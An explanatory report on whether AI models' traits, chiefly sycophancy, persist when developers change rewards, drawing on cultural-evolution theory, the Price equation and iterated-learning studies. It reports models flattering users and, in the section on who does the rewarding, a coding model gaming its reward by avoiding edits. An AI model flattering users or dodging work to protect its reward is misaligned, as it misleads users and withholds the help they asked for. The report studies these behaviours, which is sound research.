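# Changes in what AI models are rewarded for, as natural experiments on which traits persist

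## How AI models come by their traits, and what a natural experiment is

Large language models are the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them flatter their users, write longer answers than the question needs, guess confidently when they do not know the answer, and overuse certain words. Each of these habits is a *trait*, a measurable tendency in a model's output. Researchers call flattery *sycophancy*, and use the word for any agreement, praise or validation that goes beyond what the facts support.

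An AI model may flatter users because its company rewards flattery, perhaps unintentionally, or because the training process produces flattering models more or less whatever the company rewards. Both explanations are consistent with most models being flattering, so counting flattering models can't distinguish them, but a change in the rewards might. If the reward was sustaining the flattery, it should go away when the company stops rewarding it. If the training process was producing it anyway, it would persist, or return after the company had trained it out. A change in what a company rewards is called an *incentive shift*. Several have happened in public, including OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

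### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, called pre-training, they feed a neural network a vast amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of answering questions. A model can pick up a trait at this stage because the text contains it. For example, people defer to experts in what they write, and a network that predicts such writing well will tend to defer to experts too.

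*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example requests paired with good responses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people write some of these responses and existing models write others. If an existing model flatters, the new model can learn to flatter from its responses. *Carry-over* is the persistence of a trait through old weights or old model-written text. It can happen even when the trait isn't rewarded and the learning process doesn't favor it.

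Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each score is a *reward signal*, and the developer combines several, giving each a weight. OpenAI's signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Developers often score what people like with a reward model, a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. If those people tend to prefer agreeable answers, the reward model will tend to score such answers higher.

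*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's answers. In the ideal case, this training takes the starting model's range of answers and shifts probability towards those with high reward. Agreement with a user's false belief grows if agreeing answers tend to earn more reward than correcting ones. It hardly changes on questions where the starting model almost always corrects the user, because there are few agreeing answers to make more likely. The weighting of different reward signals also matters. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on the method, offers the intuition that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to move, so one signal can overpower the rest.

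In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that models were nearly as sycophantic before training on human preferences as after it, although most writers on sycophancy have blamed that training. They took three open model families whose developers had published a copy from each training stage, and ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. After fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of social flattery, for instance, OLMo 3 7B scored 53% as a base model, 84% after fine-tuning and 88% after preference training.

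This is good evidence about where the trait enters these three small models, but weaker evidence about what originally created it. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, leading commercial models wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data, and those models had themselves been through preference training. Human ratings could therefore have created the trait in the commercial models, and the fine-tuning data could have passed it on to the smaller ones.

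"Sycophancy" also covers behaviours that appear at different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 copies from five model lineages. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that the prompt suggested, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. Giving up a correct answer when the user merely objects ("Are you sure?") was largely absent from the base models they could test but present in every post-trained one.

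Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints, or saved copies, from 30 lineages, and found both kinds of yielding before post-training in most of them. In OLMo-3 7B, a user's contrary opinion raised the chance of the model dropping its answer by 24 percentage points late in ordinary pre-training. Within 2,000 more training steps, after the developers had begun mixing in instruction-style text, the increase was 59 points. In another model, Apertus v1 8B, the effect stayed small until fine-tuning. These results may differ from those of Yao and colleagues because the studies used different models, or because Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first answer themselves instead of letting the model give its own. Either way, a modern base model doesn't reliably show what text prediction alone produces, because its pre-training may have included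 instruction-style text.

### Who does the rewarding

Users reward a model by rating its answers and by coming back. These reactions affect the model only when the developer uses them in training, so the speed of their influence depends on how quickly the developer does so. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions into reward for its coding model, Composer, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At one point the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. The rate of editing fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

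Markets work more slowly. Leaderboards (public rankings of models) and sales figures affect which models stay in use and what developers aim for in the next release, which is usually months away, but they cannot directly change a model's weights. They also reward only traits that affect rankings or sales. Cursor writes in *Composer 2.5*, its announcement of a later version, that communication style matters for real-world usefulness but that existing benchmarks measure it poorly. A ranking based on those benchmarks would have little effect on style, whatever customers thought of it.

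Developers have the most direct control over a model's traits, since they choose the reward signals and how much weight each gets, including users' ratings. Some of their tools work much faster than others. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, in a single night, and took about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of the model. Updates involving new post-training took longer, and the company released five major ones in roughly the model's first year. Developers also write rules of behaviour, but these affect a model only through the training and testing that implement them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI released the flattering update even though its Model Spec explicitly told its models not to be sycophantic.

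### Selection, learning bias and attraction

Researchers in cultural evolution study why some names, stories and techniques last, and they have long argued over a version of the same question. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) illustrate the two sides with baby names and Cinderella. Parents copy an existing name exactly, and a name becomes common because more parents pick it. This is *selection*, a change in how common a trait is because people keep, copy or use variants with the trait more than variants without it.

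People retelling Cinderella almost always remember the gist and put it in their own words, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep appearing, perhaps because they are so memorable. This is an example of *attraction*, in which a population shifts towards certain forms because learners change what they receive in the same direction. Some theorists use the word for every directional change in culture, including selection. This report uses the narrower sense, which Acerbi and Mesoudi prefer, because the broader one doesn't distinguish attraction from selection.

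Attraction can arise from a *learning bias*, a tendency of the learning process to produce a trait however often the trait appears in its input. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes a case from the psychologists Singleton and Newport, of a child whose parents had learned American Sign Language late and used parts of its grammar inconsistently. The child signed much more consistently than they did, so he had not copied that consistency from them.

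A weak bias in individual learners can have a large effect as a language passes from one learner to the next. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which adults learned an invented language whose plural marker varied at random between *fip* and *tay*. Most learners reproduced the variation fairly accurately. But each learner learned from the previous learner's output, and after five generations the noun usually determined the marker. If each learner instead learns from several people, those people's individual patterns blend together, and the language may stay variable even though every learner is biased against variability.

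Evolutionary theorists care which process is at work because selection needs inheritance. If a favoured variant comes out different each time someone copies it, selection cannot preserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes this as a trade-off, in which highly faithful copying lets even very small selective forces preserve a useful variant, while less faithful copying requires stronger ones. A trait that learners rebuild each time does not depend on faithful copying. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, note that such a trait may change at every transmission and still be stable in the population, so long as the changes converge. One of their examples is dry stone walling. Imitation alone cannot pass on the skill, because every stone presents a new problem, but gravity constrains all wallers in the same way.

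The two processes can also push in the same direction. In an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas, which Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss, people retold stories along a chain, and the disgusting details survived best. In another version, participants could only choose which stories to read and pass on, without altering them. The more disgusting material again survived best, and the milder material disappeared completely. Someone who saw only the surviving stories would have had trouble telling which process had produced them, and someone looking at today's flattering models is in roughly the same position.

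Whether a trait counts as persisting also depends on how specifically it is described. Storytellers retell Cinderella with the same plot but different sentences, and flattery may likewise persist in models even as their particular phrases of praise change.

Language models are unusual because they can fall at either extreme of how faithfully one generation copies the last. A company that continues training an existing model starts from an exact copy of its weights, which is far more faithful than any storyteller's retelling. A company that trains a new model from raw text passes on only what survives in the data. If an old trait reappears in the new model, either the data carried it or the learning process produced it again.

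### Natural experiments

The direct test would be to train the same commercial model twice under different rewards, but outsiders cannot do that. Public health researchers similarly cannot impose a law on a random half of a country, so they look for a *natural experiment*. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure.

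Scotland created a natural experiment on 1 May 2018, when it set a minimum price of 50 pence per unit of alcohol and England did not. Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, compared monthly rates of deaths wholly attributable to alcohol in the two countries from 2012 to the end of 2020. They estimated that the policy cut such deaths in Scotland by 13.4% (95% confidence interval 8.3% to 18.4%). From late 2019 the death rate rose in both countries to its highest level in the period, so without the comparison with England, someone might have concluded that the policy had failed.

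A natural experiment needs a change with a known date, a comparison that did not change, and the same measurement before and after. The study had all three, but changes in what AI models are rewarded for rarely provide good versions of all three.

The dates of model updates are often available, but an update seldom contains only one change. OpenAI writes that it often tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model, so if a trait changes with an update, any of those adjustments may be the cause.

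Researchers can compare the changed model with another company's models, or with an older model that stayed the same. They can also track a second trait that the new reward should not affect, much as Wyper and colleagues used deaths from genitourinary conditions as an additional check. These comparisons don't remove the problem that companies choose what to change and when. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* gives a similar example, in which a fast-food chain voluntarily puts calorie counts on its menus and its customers may differ from other chains' customers in ways that nobody measured. A company that stops rewarding flattery has probably just had complaints about it, and is likely to be taking other steps to reduce it too.

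Comparing models on the same measurement can still mislead. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models when a prompt suggested a wrong one, because they held their original answers more firmly. The suggestion itself influenced them at least as much, so someone who counted only changed answers would mistakenly report a fall in sycophancy. In three of the five lineages, presenting the answer as the user's opinion, rather than merely mentioning it, added more influence in the released model than in the base model.

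### What "frequency" counts

A claim that a trait became rarer needs a denominator. Researchers can measure the share of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts that show the trait, the share of released models that show it above some threshold, or the share of all the answers people receive that show it.

A hypothetical company has two models. Model A flatters in 30% of its responses and model B in 10%, and A handles 80% of conversations, so 26% of all answers flatter. The company then sends 80% of conversations to B, and the figure drops to 14%. Neither model has changed, and one of the two still flatters more than a fifth of the time. This is a *composition effect*, a change in overall frequency caused by a different mix of traffic or models, without a change in any model. Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Experiments*, warn of the same problem in public health,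 where a change in who makes up a population can look like the effect of a policy. When OpenAI returned its users to an earlier GPT-4o, it moved the traffic within about a day. That shows how the company responded, but it isn't evidence about whether a flattering model stops flattering once it is no longer rewarded for it.

Counts over responses depend on the prompts used. Huang and Cai found that models with the same base and similar average rates of yielding could yield on quite different questions, depending on their post-training. A trait may therefore disappear from one kind of conversation and appear in another without changing the average.

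## What selection and learning bias predict when rewards change

Rewards and the learning process probably both contribute to most traits, so predicting only that a trait will disappear or persist when rewards change isn't enough. A small mathematical model gives predictions exact enough to compare with data, and shows that some obvious ways of interpreting the data lead to wrong conclusions.

### A model with two steps

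Let p be the frequency of a trait, the share of responses that show it. A generation is one round in which a model learns from what earlier models wrote or from the scores their responses earned. p changes twice in each generation.

Selection makes the first change. Let w be the relative success of responses with the trait, meaning how many copies one of them leaves to the next generation for each copy that a response without the trait leaves. The frequency after selection, p*, is

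p* = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Suppose 60 of every 100 responses flatter the user and w is 1.5. The 60 flattering responses count for 90 and the other 40 count for 40, so the flattering share rises to 90 out of 130, or 69%. The share would fall if w were below 1 and stay the same if w were 1.

Learning makes the second change. Let m be the share of cases in which the learner rebuilds the behaviour in its own way instead of copying it, and let a be the frequency with which it then produces the trait. The frequency in the next generation, p′, is

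p′ = (1 − m)p* + ma

If the learner rebuilds half of all cases (m = 0.5) and flatters in 60% of those (a = 0.6), the 69% becomes 65%.

Both steps give existing models. Selection alone gives the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, and selection with directed mutation gives biologists' quasi-species model. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* treats both as closely related to the Price equation, discussed below.

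### The same change in rewards, two outcomes

This example compares two invented traits. Learners copy the first, the "copied trait", almost perfectly. They rebuild it in only 2% of cases, and the trait appears in 10% of those (m = 0.02, a = 0.1). They rebuild the second, the "rebuilt trait", half the time, and it appears in 60% of those cases (m = 0.5, a = 0.6). For a long time both traits have w = 1.5, so a response with the trait leaves three copies for every two left by a response without it. Then the incentives reverse and w drops to 0.667, so a response with the trait leaves two copies for every three left by a response without it.

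| | Copied trait | Rebuilt trait |
|---|---|---|
| Stable frequency while w = 1.5 | 95% | 68% |
| 1 generation after w falls to 0.667 | 91% | 59% |
| 5 generations after | 58% | 51% |
| 10 generations after | 14% | 50% |
| New stable frequency | 0.6% | 50% |

The copied trait nearly disappears. The rebuilt trait loses about a quarter of its frequency and then levels off at 50%, although the penalty still applies. It stays there because, in each generation, selection lowers the frequency to 40% and learning raises it back to 50%.

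The learning process that now keeps the trait common made it less common under the old reward. In each generation, selection raised the trait's frequency from 68% to 76%, and learning brought it back to 68%, because learners left to themselves produce the trait only 60% of the time.

### The Price equation

The two steps correspond to the two terms of the Price equation. George Price derived it for genetics and later, as *Price's equation made clear* recounts, extended it to evolutionary change of every kind, including change outside biology. In 2014 El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, built a framework on it for culture, where theorists had no agreed formal definitions of selection or fitness. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, writes it as

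w̄Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait a member of the older generation has, and w is its fitness, the number of descendants it influences. A bar marks an average and Δ a change. The left side is the change in the average trait, multiplied by average fitness. The covariance on the right is the selection term. It is positive if members with more of the trait also leave more descendants, and negative if they leave fewer. Nettle defines selection as this covariance being other than zero. The last term is the average difference between descendants and the members they learned from, with more weight on members that have more descendants. Nettle calls it the average transmission term, and it covers everything that learners do to what they receive.

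For a trait that a response either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and dividing both sides by average fitness gives

Δp = (w − 1)p(1 − p)/w̄ + m(a − p*)

where w̄ is wp + 1 − p. The first part is the selection step of the model above and the second part is the learning step.

The selection part contains p(1 − p), the variance of the trait, which is zero when no response has the trait or every response does. As Acerbi and Mesoudi explain without the algebra, selection changes the proportions of variants that already exist, so its strength depends on how much variation there is. *Guided variation*, a term from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, does not have this limit. In guided variation, individuals alter what they have learned in a consistent direction, for instance by trial and error, and pass on the altered version. This can introduce a trait that nobody in the population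 had.

Acerbi and Mesoudi equate guided variation with attraction in the narrow sense, but Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, disagrees. Under guided variation, people innovate with one mental process and copy with another, whereas Morin thinks the same processes do both. Many errors in medieval manuscripts began as copyists' attempts to correct the text, and other such attempts probably restored the original. The objection also applies to the two-step model, since a language model in training has no separate procedures for copying and rebuilding. It is therefore safer to treat m as a summary of how strongly the learner's output departs from its input than as a count of separate events.

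In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA accurately and mutations don't favour useful changes. Biologists who see steady change in one direction can therefore normally infer selection. Nettle uses a simulation to show why researchers who study culture cannot. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 singers learn songs from five singers of the generation before, and the songs gradually become simpler and more predictable. In the first version, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who on average reproduce the songs accurately. In the second, learners choose their teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers with *complicated* songs attract more learners, but the learners simplify so much that the songs get simpler anyway. The songs change along almost identical curves in all three versions,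 although selection causes the change in the first, is absent in the second, and works against the change in the third.

So we could learn very little about the cause of flattery from a graph of it rising over several years. The Price equation can't identify the cause by itself, because it describes a change that has already happened, and we need to know who influenced whom to apply it. The two-step model does make predictions, but only if we assume that m and a stay the same when w changes. An incentive shift is useful to the extent that this assumption holds. If the developer changes the training data at the same time as the reward, m and a may change too.

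### What to measure after an incentive shift

The size of the fall depends not only on whether the trait is copied or rebuilt but also on the new value of w, which outsiders rarely know. When the company reduces w from 1.5 to 0.667, the copied trait loses 94 percentage points and the rebuilt trait loses 18. If it reduces w only to 1.1, the copied trait settles at 81%. A trait that learners copy faithfully needs only a slight advantage to become very common, so a company can remove most of the reward for it and see little change.

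Speed is even easier to misread, and is informative only over several generations. In the first generation after the shift, the rebuilt trait falls by 9 points and the copied trait by only 4, so measuring a single update would suggest that the rebuilt trait responds more strongly to incentives. The difference again comes from variation, because selection has few alternatives to favour when 95% of responses have the trait. The copied trait falls fastest around the sixth generation, by about 11 points, when the rebuilt trait has almost stopped changing.

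The frequency at which the trait settles is better evidence. Under the harshest possible penalty, responses that show the trait are never copied, and the frequency would settle at m × a, which is 0.2% for the copied trait and 30% for the rebuilt one. To reduce it further, the developer would have to change the learner so that it rebuilt the behaviour less often, or produced the trait less often when it did.

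The most informative measurement is how often the trait appears one generation after someone has removed it completely. If p is zero, p* is also zero whatever w is, because selection cannot favour a trait that no response has. The trait's frequency in the next generation is then m × a, which is 30% for the rebuilt trait and 0.2% for the copied one. This *return-from-zero test* has a large practical advantage because the first generation's result doesn't depend on the reward.

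It takes a second generation to tell whether learners often rebuild the behaviour and sometimes produce the trait, or seldom rebuild it but always produce the trait when they do. If the trait no longer affects success (w = 1), its frequency in the second generation is 2 − m times its frequency in the first. The rebuilt trait goes from 30% to 45%, a ratio of 1.5, so m must be 0.5 and a must be 0.6.

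Morin's comparison with a faulty photocopier shows why a trait that is already common reveals little about a learner's bias. The machine makes every copy slightly darker than the original. Repeatedly copying the copies eventually produces a completely black sheet, and from then on the machine seems to work perfectly, because a copy of a black sheet is black. A visitor could find the fault by copying a white sheet. Similarly, removing a trait and training again can reveal a learner's bias.

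Portrait painting provides a human precedent, though a less clean one. Infants and adults tend to prefer faces that look straight at them, but some societies have had norms about where the sitter in a portrait should look. Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, regard the periods after such norms relaxed as the crucial test cases. Morin's earlier study of portraits from Renaissance Europe and from Korea under the Joseon dynasty found a gradual trend towards the direct gaze in both, which suggests that the preference outlasted the norms. Morin accepts Acerbi and Mesoudi's criticism that the study cannot show whether painters adjusted what they had learned or chose direct-gaze portraits as their models. The trend was slow, so selection had plenty of time to contribute.

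The same difficulty arises with AI models. A single reinforcement-learning run scores responses many times, so what looks like one update may contain many rounds of selection. If the old reward of 1.5 were still in place, even the copied trait would rise from zero to 17% within ten rounds. The test works best when someone measures the new model before any reward has acted on it. The experiments on chains of models in the next section come closest to this because they leave rewards out.

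Learners may also be drawn towards different ideas or behaviours. In the two-step model, a learner that rebuilds a behaviour ignores what it received. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe an older model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which the outcome depends heavily on what the learner received. People's ideas about the moon range from "it has intentions" to "it is a big rock", and each learner shifts towards whichever extreme, or attractor, is nearer to the idea they heard. If people are even slightly more likely to copy those who lean towards "it is a big rock", everyone ends up believing that, however strong the pull of the other extreme. Claidière and Sperber replied in 2007 that real learners sometimes escape an attractor, and that once the model allows for this, the strengths of selection and attraction both affect the result.

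Suppose training could lead equally well to a flattering manner or a blunt one, depending on where the model started. Learning would then have a strong effect but wouldn't protect either manner against a change in rewards, because a small reward could decide between them. A learning bias makes a trait persist only if it pulls towards the trait from wherever the model starts, which is what the return-from-zero test checks.

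### Why a trait may persist

A trait can survive an incentive shift without passing any of these tests, because selection may be slow. Suppose learners copy a trait perfectly (m = 0) and the new incentives put it at a 5% disadvantage (w = 0.95). Each generation multiplies the odds of the trait by 0.95, so its frequency takes about 57 generations to fall from 95% to 50%. After five generations, roughly as many major updates as GPT-4o received in its first year, the trait would still be at 94%. An observer might well report that it had resisted the incentives, even though the example involves no learning bias.

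It also matters whether the company penalises the trait or just stops rewarding it. If w falls from 1.5 to 1, selection stops acting in either direction. The rebuilt trait falls from 68% to 60% within a few generations, while the copied trait is still at 79% after ten, because only the occasional rebuilt case removes it. Copying alone can preserve a trait for a long time when it is neither rewarded nor penalised, so someone who ranked the two traits by how well they lasted would get the order backwards.

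When a trait persists, there are three main possible causes. Only one of them, *regeneration*, supports the learning-bias explanation. In regeneration, a learning bias produces the trait again after a developer has removed or penalised it.

A trait may also persist through carry-over from old weights or old model-written text, as seems to have happened with the word "goblin" in OpenAI's models. Carry-over can look much like regeneration. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes writes it correctly, so the right spelling reappears although the lecturer never wrote it. But the student presumably learned that spelling somewhere else. A language model that flatters after training on unflattering examples may likewise have learned to flatter from text it saw months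 earlier. To rule this out, a developer would have to train a new model without the old weights or any text from the old models and see whether the trait came back.

The remaining possible explanation for a trait's persistence is that the reward never really changed. A company can announce that it no longer wants flattery while its reward model, trained on older human choices, still scores flattering answers higher. Or it may stop rewarding a trait directly but keep rewarding something that tends to accompany it. If raters like thorough answers and thorough answers are usually long, training will still favor length after the company stops rewarding it directly. The developer can check for this by comparing the scores of responses with and without the trait, which is essentially measuring the covariance in the Price equation. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't see the scores.

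### Moths and bacteria

Biologists have studied both a trait that became less common after its advantage ended and one that didn't. Dark peppered moths spread in industrial Britain, where soot had blackened the bark they rest on, hiding them from birds. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* links the later return of the pale form to the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s, after which pollution declined and lichen grew back on the trees. Near Cambridge, dark moths fell from 12% of those caught in light traps in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

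The evidence that birds caused the decline is unusually direct, because the biologist Michael Majerus measured the disadvantage of dark moths instead of inferring it from the decline. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, analysed his experiment, in which he released 4,864 moths over six years, at low densities and in places where moths naturally rest. A dark moth's chance of surviving the day was about 91% of a pale moth's. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* cites estimates from 26 British sites that put the disadvantage of dark moths at 11% on average. In the two-step model with perfect copying, a trait with that disadvantage would still take about 25 generations to fall from 95% to 50%.

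By contrast, resistance to sulphonamides, an old class of antibiotics, persisted after prescriptions fell. According to Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, British prescriptions dropped from around 3 million in 1991 to 77,000 in 1999, yet resistance in the gut bacterium *E. coli* was still high in 1999 and 2004. Pennings offers three possible explanations, each with a counterpart in the two-step model. Resistance may not reduce the bacteria's fitness, in which case the fall in prescribing lowered w only to 1. The resistance genes may sit next to other useful genes and spread along with them. Vets may also have kept using the drugs, so that resistance kept some of its advantage. *Genomic Microbial Epidemiology Is Needed to Comprehend the Global Problem* supports the second explanation, reporting that bacteria often carry sulphonamide resistance together with genes for resistance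 to ampicillin, streptomycin and trimethoprim.

None of the three involves bacteria evolving the resistance again. The resistance persisted after a 98% cut in the prescriptions that had favoured it, and inheritance and leftover selection are enough to explain why. For AI models, this means that persistence on its own is weak evidence of a learning bias, even after a very large change in incentives.

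### Deliberate retraining, and two meanings of "attraction"

Companies deliberately change traits they dislike instead of waiting for selection to remove them. A developer who receives complaints about flattery can write training examples without it, or tell the model in its system prompt not to flatter. If flattery then falls, the cause may be that decision rather than competition between variants. Lewens makes a similar argument about human culture in *Cultural selection*. The Tukanoan people of Amazonia have an elaborate way of making poisonous manioc safe to eat, which other writers treat as a product of blind copying and selection. Lewens argues that nobody can explain how the method arose without giving weight to people's judgement and their liking for fermented food.

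The objection is partly right. When a developer rewrites the training examples, the resulting change is closer to guided variation than to selection, except that the developer does the guiding. But reinforcement learning does select among responses, because it makes high-scoring ones more likely, even though the developer chose the scoring rule deliberately. Acerbi and Mesoudi note that conscious and unconscious selection have the same consequences for a population.

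If flattery falls after a company campaigns against it, this shows that the trait responds to what the company wants, but not that selection caused the fall. That matters less for the question of which traits persist, because the return-from-zero test works however the developer removed the trait. Absence is harder to interpret when the removal was deliberate. If flattery stays away, the learning process may have no tendency to produce it, or the developer may be suppressing it in every new version. A trait's absence therefore counts against a learning bias only if the developer has stopped working to keep it out.

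Whether reinforcement learning counts as selection also depends on the unit being counted. In an experiment that Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss, people passed several stories along a chain. Those about social relationships survived largely intact, and the others nearly disappeared. This is selection if the unit is the story, since some stories spread and others did not, but it looks like transformation if the unit is the person, because each person passed on a different collection from the one they received. Reinforcement learning is ambiguous in the same way, because it selects among responses but transforms the model. Neither description is wrong, but switching between them within an argument can make any result fit either explanation. The natural unit is the response when studying a change within one model and the model when studying a leaderboard.

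A deeper disagreement concerns the word "attraction", which Claidière and colleagues use in the broad sense that includes selection. They describe a population with a table that gives each type of item's average effect on how common every type will be at the next step. When items affect only their own type, the table reduces to ordinary selection. In other cases, types also turn into one another. For example, English speakers first pronounced "data" as "dar-ta", as in Latin, and then increasingly as "day-ta". They suppose that both pronunciations reinforce themselves equally strongly, but that people who hear "dar-ta" often switch to "day-ta", because it fits English better, while people who hear "day-ta" seldom switch to "dar-ta". In their model, "day-ta" starts at one utterance in a thousand and levels off at 86% of utterances.

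The two-step model fits into such a table. When m is zero, responses with the trait produce only responses with the trait, and only selection remains. Raising m lets each kind of response produce the other. So, mathematically, Claidière and colleagues are right that selection is a special case.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues use the term "attraction" broadly enough that rewards count as one of its causes. They argue that these causes can lie in the environment as well as in the mind. A stew recipe may evolve because of which ingredients are available locally, and they say that leaving out such causes would defeat the purpose of a theory meant to explain culture. A company's reward signal is likewise part of a model's environment. In this broad sense, flattery is an example of attraction whether it disappears or survives when the reward changes, so no result of a test comparing attraction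 with selection could count against attraction.

Advocates of the broad theory say plainly that "attraction" describes what needs explaining and does not explain it, so this isn't a defect in the theory. Claidière and colleagues would ask what part of the attraction is due to selection, which is much the same question in different words. But the tests above need the narrow sense of "attraction", because they compare the learners' own changes with the effect of the rewards.

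The boundary between selection and learning bias can still shift over time. Scott-Phillips and colleagues count acquired skills and beliefs, along with inborn preferences, among the psychological causes of attraction. By that definition, if rewards led one model to flatter users and its responses entered the next model's training text, the next model's resulting tendency to flatter would count as a learning bias. Under the narrow definition, that tendency is carry-over, and training on text without those responses should remove it.

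## What happens to traits when models learn from models without rewards

When a company changes its rewards, outsiders cannot see what its models would have done without any reward. Researchers can create that condition by passing text from one model to the next, or by training each model on the previous one's output, without scoring any of it. If separate chains of models still change in the same direction, the models themselves are probably causing the change.

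### Convergence to the prior

The theory of such chains is older than chat models. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain in which each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, infers a language from them, and produces sentences for the next. Each learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for every possible language before hearing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

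P(h | d) = P(d | h)P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a language and d is the set of sentences the learner hears. The learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, far enough down the chain, the probability that a learner speaks a language is its prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. The influence of the first sentences fades because they are a single piece of evidence, while the prior affects every learner's inference.

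For example, suppose two languages, A and B, share a word and agree on whether it applies to half of all objects, but disagree on the rest. Each learner observes whether the previous speaker uses the word for one object, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and the prior probability of A is 60%. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that a learner uses A is 36% after one step, 50% after two and 59% after five. If the first speaker uses A, the chance falls to 76% after one step and 60% after five. With larger samples of speech, the chance would still converge to 60%, but more slowly.

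In the two-step model, this is the case where w = 1. The trait's frequency approaches a, which corresponds to the prior, and its distance from a shrinks by a fraction m each generation.

The result requires that all learners share the same prior, produce sentences in the same way, and know how likely each sentence is in each language. Each must learn from one predecessor, or from one random member of a large population. The chain must be able to get from any language to any other, and no language may attract more learners than another, since that would be selection.

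Learners must also choose at random in proportion to the updated probabilities. If they always choose the most probable language instead, A's long-run share in the example is 95%, whether the prior gives A 51% or 90%. A trait that is very common at the end of a chain may therefore come from a slight bias.

*Iterated Learning* (2007) describes an experiment in which people learned a mathematical function from earlier participants' answers, and the chains of learners converged as the theory predicts. Griffiths and Kalish include in a learner's prior everything that makes a language easier to learn, such as knowledge from other domains, so a prior need not be innate. A language model's prior therefore includes the effects of its earlier training, and a chain of models trained without rewards may converge on a habit that past rewards created.

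### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. In each chain, the first copy of a model received a human-written text and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. Each later copy received the same instruction and the previous copy's text. For every model and instruction, the researchers ran five chains of 50 generations from each of 20 abstracts, news articles and social media comments.

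They tracked four properties: toxicity (a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful), positivity (a sentiment score from −1 to 1), difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial value:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 0, the starting text doesn't affect the prediction. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to one fixed point, I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this point the attractor's *position* and 1 − s its *strength*.

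Suppose the slope is 0.3 and the intercept is 0.42. The strength is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the position is 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. After 50 generations, a text that starts at 0.1 should rise to 0.45, and one that starts at 0.9 should fall to 0.69. After another 50 generations, they should be at about 0.56 and 0.63.

Toxicity showed the strongest attraction, quickly falling to near zero in most chains. Its attractors were stronger than those for length by 0.24 to 0.47 (95% credible interval). Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. One starting text was an angry comment to someone who had sneered at the writer's combat experience in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of continuation, GPT-3.5 was writing a loving farewell to a dead friend, whereas 50 rounds of rephrasing still left a message ending a friendship over the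 insults.

This makes sense because each model passes on only its own continuation, so the original text soon stops constraining what comes next. To test whether freedom was responsible, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction was stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length.

An attractor that is strong over 50 generations can have a weak effect in each one. In the two-step model without selection, rebuilding 2.4% of cases per generation produces a strength of 0.7 after 50 generations, but moves the population only 11% of the way to the attractor after five. A company may release only a few model generations in several years, so a bias that dominates a telephone game could be hard to see in its products.

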